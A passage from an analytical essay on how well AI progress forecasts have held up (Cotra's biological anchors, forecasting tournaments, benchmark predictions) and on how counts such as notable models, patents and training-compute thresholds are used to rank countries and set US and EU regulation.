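| 3.6-fold a year to 2025, then 2.3-fold | 2.8 | 2051 |
| 10.7-fold a year to 2025, then 2.3-fold | 5.1 | 2044 |
| 10.7-fold a year throughout | 5.1 | 2032 |

Five years of faster growth bring the date forward by seven years, even if growth then drops to Cotra's later rate. If the faster growth continues, the date comes almost two decades earlier.

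Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. This overstates the effect of the new growth rates, which alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox cutting the compute needed from about 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That guess is much harder to check than a growth rate.

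The threefold figure for algorithms is also an estimate. Ho and colleagues, whose work is behind figures of this kind, put the gain at anywhere from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. If the true gain was 1.5-fold, effective compute grew about 5.4-fold a year and after five years was about 8 times higher than Cotra expected, rather than 230 times.

Cotra had started from Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet result, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, but assumed slower progress because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a vague goal like transforming the economy. Alexander thinks the adjustment went the wrong way, because by then researchers had already found the easy improvements on AlexNet's task, while many remained at the frontier. Even the unadjusted figure would have closed only about a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was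 the component that had received the least research.

### One wrong number or a wrong method?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that people can often tell that an invention will come eventually but can almost never say when, unless it is about two years away. He also argued that the computation used by evolution or a brain is a poor guide to what engineers will need, because engineers work by different means. And if existing methods would take until the 2050s, he expected researchers to find better ones first, so any date from this calculation would be too late.

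Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", a joke that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. When the forecasts were made, Moravec's two dates were 22 and 41 years away, Kurzweil's and Legg's a little under 30, and Cotra's 30. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that this pattern does little to undermine Cotra's report, given how the earlier forecasts compare with the alternatives of their time. That is fair, since a joke about past forecasts can't identify an error in a new calculation. But the five dates average 30 years, which is a reason to suspect that forecasters adjust their inputs until the answer feels reasonable.

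The blogger nostalgebraist argued more narrowly that Cotra's model mostly restated its assumption that Moore's law would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper, even a simulation of evolution eventually becomes affordable. The assumption has mattered little so far, because most of the growth in physical compute has come from higher spending. Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers, which turned out to be the model's most important weakness.

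Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety at Apollo Research, objected that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for key variables. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

Alexander argues that the model was good but was spoiled by one badly estimated number. He says it got the hard parts right, since compute did drive progress, effective compute proved a useful way to describe better methods, and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. He also argues that the strange anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date.

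Critics of this defence point to the reasoning models of late 2024. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still scored far higher, so the relationship between training compute and capability changed, as Yudkowsky had said such relationships would. They also object to averaging the anchors. Averaging improves an estimate when each guess is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but critics doubt that computation in worms has any connection to the answer.

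The critics are right that Alexander's defence covers only half of the model. Researchers have now measured how fast compute grew, but nobody knows how much compute transformative AI needs, so the anchors remain untested. The short-horizon anchor may be tested soon. If the largest training run of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and algorithms became three times as efficient each year for six years, that run was equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods. The anchor's median is about ten times higher, or roughly one more year of growth at the recent pace.

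Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor already ruled out, because today's models can handle tasks that take people seconds and even hours. He confuses the length of the tasks a model can complete with Cotra's horizon, which is the length of experience a model must learn from. A model that learns mainly by predicting the next token may be able to complete much longer tasks. METR's rising time horizons could therefore be evidence for the short-horizon anchor, although developers now also train models on longer tasks.

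Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's report but argues that its calculation can still limit the range of plausible dates. The upper part of Cotra's range looks more reliable than the lower part, since the report put little probability on a date before 2031.

The dispute matters because funders used the forecast. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky charges that a median forecast of 30 years or more shaped which AI safety work Open Philanthropy paid for. One commenter, who had worked at an organisation Open Philanthropy funded, agrees that this was roughly its view in 2020 but doubts that it changed many grants for technical research. The commenter considers compute-based forecasting flawed but better than the alternatives, and thinks the original report's main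 fault was leaving out the speed-up from AI systems that help with research.

### Superforecasters and the same inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on general forecasting questions) tried to persuade one another. Some questions matched Cotra's inputs closely enough to compare directly.

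| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost afterwards | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' median numbers, Cotra's model gives a date of about 2090 instead of 2050. Spending accounts for the largest part of the difference. Hadshar notes that by 2023 a training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected by the end of 2024. Outside estimates put the cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at about $400 million. By those estimates, Cotra's spending figure was two or three times too high, and the superforecasters' figure was more than ten times too low, although they had two more years of data.

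The superforecasters were more optimistic about algorithmic progress than Cotra, and closer to the truth, though the comparison is rough because their question was about ImageNet and Cotra's number was for transformative AI. They did not accept Cotra's framework. Their inputs to it imply a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer when organisers asked directly was under 4%.

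### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

Benchmark forecasts are much easier to judge because the result is a number on a known date. In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four tests each June from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%.

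The forecasters expected models to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. They had predicted 52% for 2025, so models came within two points of that level three years early. On the logistic scale, which allows for the S-shape of benchmark curves, they expected a gain of 0.7, but models gained 2.6. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tail of the forecast distributions.

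The researchers behind the record MATH score released it on the day the question closed. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the result would have been much lower. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting team, for a prediction with no such limit, and the 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Steinhardt had thought the contest's forecasts were too optimistic.

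The forecasts for the other two tests had smaller errors. Scores on Something Something v2, which tests how well models recognise actions in videos, rose a little faster than expected. Scores on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering rose more slowly than expected. Overall, the forecasters underestimated how capable models would become and slightly overestimated how robust they would be.

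Steinhardt also made forecasts in the next round and published the reasoning, listing possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimating how many points each would add. The results for June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range given by Hypermind's forecasters, whose median in July 2022 was about 72.5%. These results suggest that it helps to specify where gains will come from, though two questions are too few to establish who is the better forecaster.

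### The persuasion tournament's scores

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four questions about AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
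|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters expected far too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, so the superforecasters' larger errors on AI came from that subject rather than from a general lack of skill.

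The institute also compared people with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the extended trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favour simple rules, so the result doesn't show that extending a trend is more accurate than human forecasting on AI questions in particular.

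Forecasts from trend lines have also been too low for AI. When METR published its seven-month doubling time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 50 minutes. Extending that trend by a year gives about 2 hours 45 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the lower bound of that estimate was 5.3 hours. The straight line fitted to reasoning models' ECI scores was also six points too low for November 2026.

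### Forecasts for 2025

In the winter of 2024–25, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI scored the results with the survey's organisers.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
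| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Scores on Cybench and OSWorld were well above the forecast, scores on RE-Bench and FrontierMath nearly matched it, and the score on SWE-bench Verified fell short. The largest error was 20 points, roughly half the MATH error in 2022. Some respondents underestimated the Cybench score because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

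SWE-bench Verified is the exception in the other direction, with a score below the forecast. Epoch doubted that faulty tasks explained the shortfall, since other reviews had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. The flaws that OpenAI's audit found make it more likely that forecasters overestimated the score partly because they thought the test was more reliable than it was.

Respondents who expected AI to outperform all human workers before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The sample was not typical, though. Half expected that milestone by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less.

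The survey's respondents forecast benchmark scores well, but they were less accurate about AI revenue and public concern. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains some of the error, but many respondents also assumed revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

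Forecasters can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI rapidly automating AI research. The forecasters later compared its predictions for 2025 with events. By their main calculation, the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The average pace was 75% if every prediction counts equally, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute. The forecasters graded their own work, but they had little reason to make their scenario look too fast.

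### The forecasts by proxy

The table classifies each failure by whether the forecaster misjudged the proxy's growth or its link to capability. It leaves out Erdil's forecasts of model size because the most important model sizes remain unpublished.

| Proxy | Prediction | Outcome | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer speed (Moravec, 1988) | Human-level AI by about 2010 | Computers were fast enough by 2008, but AI was far behind | Link |
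| Computer speed (Kurzweil and Legg, about 2000) | Human-level AI in the late 2020s | Not yet due | Open |
| Training compute, extending OpenAI's 2018 trend | A doubling every 3.4 months, or about 550-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 | 1.5-fold by 2020 | Growth of the proxy |
| Parameters (rumour, 2021) | 100 trillion in GPT-4 | About 1.8 trillion by estimate in 2023, in a very capable model | Both |
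| Training compute, extending the trend of 2023 and early 2024 | About 6 ECI points a year | 14 points a year from September 2024, with no matching rise in compute growth | Link |
| Effective compute (Cotra, 2020) | Growth of 3.6-fold a year and transformative AI in about 2050 | Growth of about 10.7-fold by 2025; the date is undecided | Growth of the proxy; link untested |
| Cost of the largest training run (superforecasters, 2022) | $35 million by the end of 2024 | Exceeded by 2023 | Growth of the proxy |
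| Papers on arXiv (Metaculus, 2019) | About 27,400 in 2019 | 27,050, but growth in AI publications slowed in 2024 as capability sped up | Link |
| Benchmark scores (Hypermind, 2021) | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Growth of the proxy |
| Benchmark scores (AI Digest survey) | Five scores for the end of 2025 | Two nearly exact, three off by 7 to 20 points; revenue was almost double the forecast | Growth of the proxy, modestly; weak link to revenue |

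## Counts used to rank countries and set legal thresholds

Governments use many of these counts to compare countries and to decide which AI models to regulate. The results depend heavily on which count they choose. The United States is well ahead of China on some measures and far behind on others, and a legal threshold based on computation covers different models from one based on the number of users.

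### The United States and China

In the table, the ECI row uses the record-setting releases in Epoch AI's data. The other figures come from Stanford HAI.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Releases that set an ECI record, January 2023 to August 2026 | 18 | 0 |
| Best score on the Arena, March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 |
| Share of AI patents granted in 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
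| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010 to 2024 | 51.9% | 29.8% |
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited of 2024 | 46 | 41 |

Other countries rank first per person. South Korea has the most AI patents granted per 100,000 people (14.3, against 7.0 for China and 4.7 for the United States). Switzerland has the most AI authors and inventors per person in a dataset that leaves out China.

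Part of the disagreement comes from counting different kinds of work. Companies make most notable models and universities write most papers, so a country can be strong in one and weak in the other. Patent totals also depend on how readily each country's office grants patents. China's share of AI patents was under 20% a decade ago, and the American share peaked at 42.8% in 2015. The United States does better on citations, but inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country, and many Chinese patents are too recent to have been cited much.

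The publication figures have a different weakness in that a large share of papers list no country. Among the rest, China has about 29% and the United States 12%, so China would keep its lead unless the unlabelled papers were split very differently between countries. Leaving out non-English papers probably understates China's share.

Two lists of large models can give very different results for the same year. The 2024 edition of the AI Index counted 109 foundation models released in 2023 from the United States and 20 from China, a more than fivefold American lead, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford AI Index 2024 Report* (2024). *An Analysis on the Global Large-scale AI Model* (봉, 2024) counted models on an Epoch AI list that used at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute, and found 41 from the United States and 37 from China for 2023.

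The contest looks closer when measured by scores than by the number of notable models. On the Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model was 39 points ahead in March 2026. Stanford HAI reports this as a gap of 2.7% and concludes that the difference in performance has "effectively closed". The percentage means very little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing the predicted votes. Under the formula used for chess ratings, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time with a 39-point lead.

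That is a small lead, but the Arena measures which answers people like, and the best models can differ on hard tasks that voters rarely try. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high Arena rank may partly reflect adaptation to the site. American companies set all 18 ECI records. I would put more weight on the ECI for judging who has the most capable model, and more on the Arena for judging whether an ordinary user would notice the difference.

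### Goodhart's law and Chinese patents

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to get worse once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. Showing that this has happened to a count requires evidence that somebody rewarded a higher number and that the number then rose without a matching rise in what it was supposed to measure.

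Chinese patents meet the first condition. Local governments began subsidising patents in 1999, and in 2021 the national patent office ordered an end to the subsidies by 2025. Growth in granted AI patents slowed in 2024, as expected if subsidies had been inflating the total, but slower examination of applications could also explain the slowdown.

The citation data don't settle the second condition. About 44% of Chinese AI patents remain uncited ten years after publication, compared with 19% of American ones. However, the figure is 42% for South Korea and 44% for the rest of the world (excluding Europe, Japan and South Korea), so the American figure is the unusual one. Subsidies probably raised the number of Chinese patents, but these data can't show by how much.

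### The war of a hundred models

In 2023 Chinese companies released so many language models that the press called it the "war of a hundred models". The number of large Chinese models in 봉's data rose from 3 in 2022 to 37 in 2023, while the American number rose from 18 to 41. However, Stanford HAI describes the American lead in performance in 2023 as substantial. By February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was within five Arena points of the best American model.

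China also has an official count, because companies there must register generative AI services before offering them to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Registration involves a review of security and content, so the total measures how many services have permission to operate and does not directly reflect how capable they are.

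Neither count is a good example of Goodhart's law, because companies weren't trying to raise the counts. They were competing for customers and investors, and they registered because the law required it. The counts failed as measures of capability because making another product had become easy, which is also why the counts of Messenger bots and custom GPTs failed.

### South Korea's missing models

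South Korea's government reacted more directly to a count of models when its science ministry questioned the data in the AI Index of April 2024. The report ranked the country first in patents per person but counted no South Korean foundation models for 2023. Kim, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, notes in the opinion piece *Where is our AI command center?* that this placed South Korea behind the United Arab Emirates and Egypt.

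The ministry had a point, because Stanford's count of zero left out Korean models. In Bong's recount, South Korea had eight large models from 2023, the third-highest total of any country. They came from Naver, KT, LG, Samsung and other companies. The total depended on a rule that favoured large models, and it included three Samsung Gauss models, for language, code and images, which another list might have counted as one.

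The next edition included one Korean model, LG's Exaone 3.5. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'* (2025) described this as partial redemption after a "humiliating" result. The count had almost become a target by July, when the newspaper's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI* treated the addition of three LG models to Epoch's list as a good sign for the national goal of becoming one of the top three AI powers.

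The 2026 edition credited South Korea with five notable models from 2025, enough for third place, and the ministry publicised the result, according to The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026). Ten days after the report came out, the ministry announced that Stanford would raise the figure to eight. DigitalToday (2026) reported that the ministry had found omissions and asked for a recheck. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) lists the eight, five of which came from a government programme to develop Korean foundation models.

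South Korea's count therefore rose by 60% without anyone building a new model. This probably made the Korean figure more accurate, since the models exist. But it made comparisons between countries harder to interpret, because countries whose governments check the list and complain will have more complete totals than others. South Korea's rank stayed the same, because the countries just below it had one model each.

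Kim describes a clearer case of Goodhart's law, in which Korean researchers lose subsidies if they miss quotas for papers and patents. Such quotas reward researchers for splitting one result into two papers or patenting something of little value. The quotas may help explain why South Korea ranks first in patents per person, though its large electronics companies would probably file many patents anyway.

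### Parameters, compute and users in European law

The EU's AI Act uses several of these counts. Its rules for general-purpose AI models are meant to target capability, but applying them requires a practical way to decide which models they cover. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, is general enough to qualify. GPT-2 already had more than a billion parameters in 2019, so the parameter figure excludes very little.

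In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that rely mainly on compute. They treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, images or video. Epoch AI uses the same compute threshold to define a "large-scale" model.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which must have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets this test. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the line. An annex lists the evidence it should consider, including:

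- the number of parameters and the amount and quality of training data;
- training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmark results;
- the number of users, with a presumption of high impact for a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The law therefore combines measures of a model's capability with measures of how widely it is used. This makes sense for regulation, because a mediocre model that thousands of businesses depend on could cause widespread harm if it failed.

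The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, mainly to deal with missing standards and other implementation problems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

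### The higher American line

The United States has used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Biden's administration also issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that applied special controls to models above the same threshold. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

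California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, still uses this figure. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the compute used for later fine-tuning. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI.

Congress had not passed a federal equivalent by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would vary a company's duties with its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Company size is easy to check, but it indicates capability even less well than compute does, because a small company can train a very capable model if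 it rents enough chips.

### Forecasts of models above the lines

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. To estimate how many, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided that compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

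In those years, each tenfold size band of models used about ten times as much total compute as the band below it, so each band contained roughly the same number of models. When the largest training run grows tenfold, another band moves above the legal threshold.

Epoch AI worked from the largest training run, which it expected to keep growing 4.6-fold a year, and from the number of notable models.

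| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch's run from its conservative to its aggressive scenario. If Epoch's central estimate grows at a constant percentage rate between its two dates, it reaches about 120 at the start of 2029. That is about 50% higher than Kumar and Manning's figure but within their interval.

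Neither forecast is easy to check against what has happened. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be, but its newest entries date from mid-2025, barely later than the forecasts. Kumar and Manning's starting figure, from April 2025, was about 30. Only two models on the list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch has since estimated that Grok 4 is also above that level, and an estimate on LessWrong adds Claude Mythos 5 and perhaps GPT-5.5. Four or five models is far short of 30, but leading developers publish so little that the true number could be several times higher.

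The estimates for the 33 models are also uncertain. Epoch rates nine of them as high-precision and ten as speculative, and six are within 20% of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The developer's description of Inflection-2.5 implies 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, but Epoch rounded it up because the model outperformed a predecessor that had used 10²⁵. Epoch estimates GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, about three times the figure for GPT-4. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, it would be over the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

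None of these figures shows how many models a regulator must supervise. Kumar and Manning point out that EU law doesn't apply to a model released only in China, and that its rules may not cover image and video generators. But companies that modify someone else's model may have duties of their own. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that companies use internally and never release, which would be missing from any public list.

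### Why regulators accept an imperfect number

The AI Act's recitals describe compute as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities and say that the threshold should change over time. They add that compute is practical to use because developers must plan and reserve it in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will exceed the threshold. Nobody can know a model's benchmark scores that early, and thorough testing may take months.

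Outsiders find compute hard to estimate, but this is less of a problem for a regulator, which can ask for the developer's records. Hiding the use of thousands of chips is also harder than deliberately doing badly on a capability test or training towards a good score. And with a fixed threshold, a small company can tell that it has no duties without paying for an evaluation.

The case against the threshold is that it covers the wrong models. Llama 3.1-405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 scores 11 points higher on the ECI, but its base model, DeepSeek-V3, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European presumption therefore applies to Llama but not to the stronger DeepSeek-R1, unless the Commission designates it. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, criticises South Korea's AI law for similar reasons,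 calling compute thresholds blunt and arguing for oversight based on performance.

A developer could also avoid the rules by training just below the threshold and using more compute when the model answers questions. The EU's definition of training compute includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, which closes some loopholes but not this one. Kumar and Manning warn that the rules might also discourage companies from releasing models above the threshold, so the law could change the number of models they were trying to forecast.

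Whether the line is now too low or too high depends on its purpose. A line of 10²⁵ FLOP is too low for a law meant to cover only the few most advanced models, because frontier models now use far more compute. Kumar and Manning found that a line set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. The 10²⁵ line may be too high for a law meant to cover every model that can do certain dangerous things. If efficiency triples each year, 10²⁵ FLOP gives as much performance after three years as 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP did at the start.

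Most of the political pressure has been to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number without new legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to doing so by April 2026, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months.
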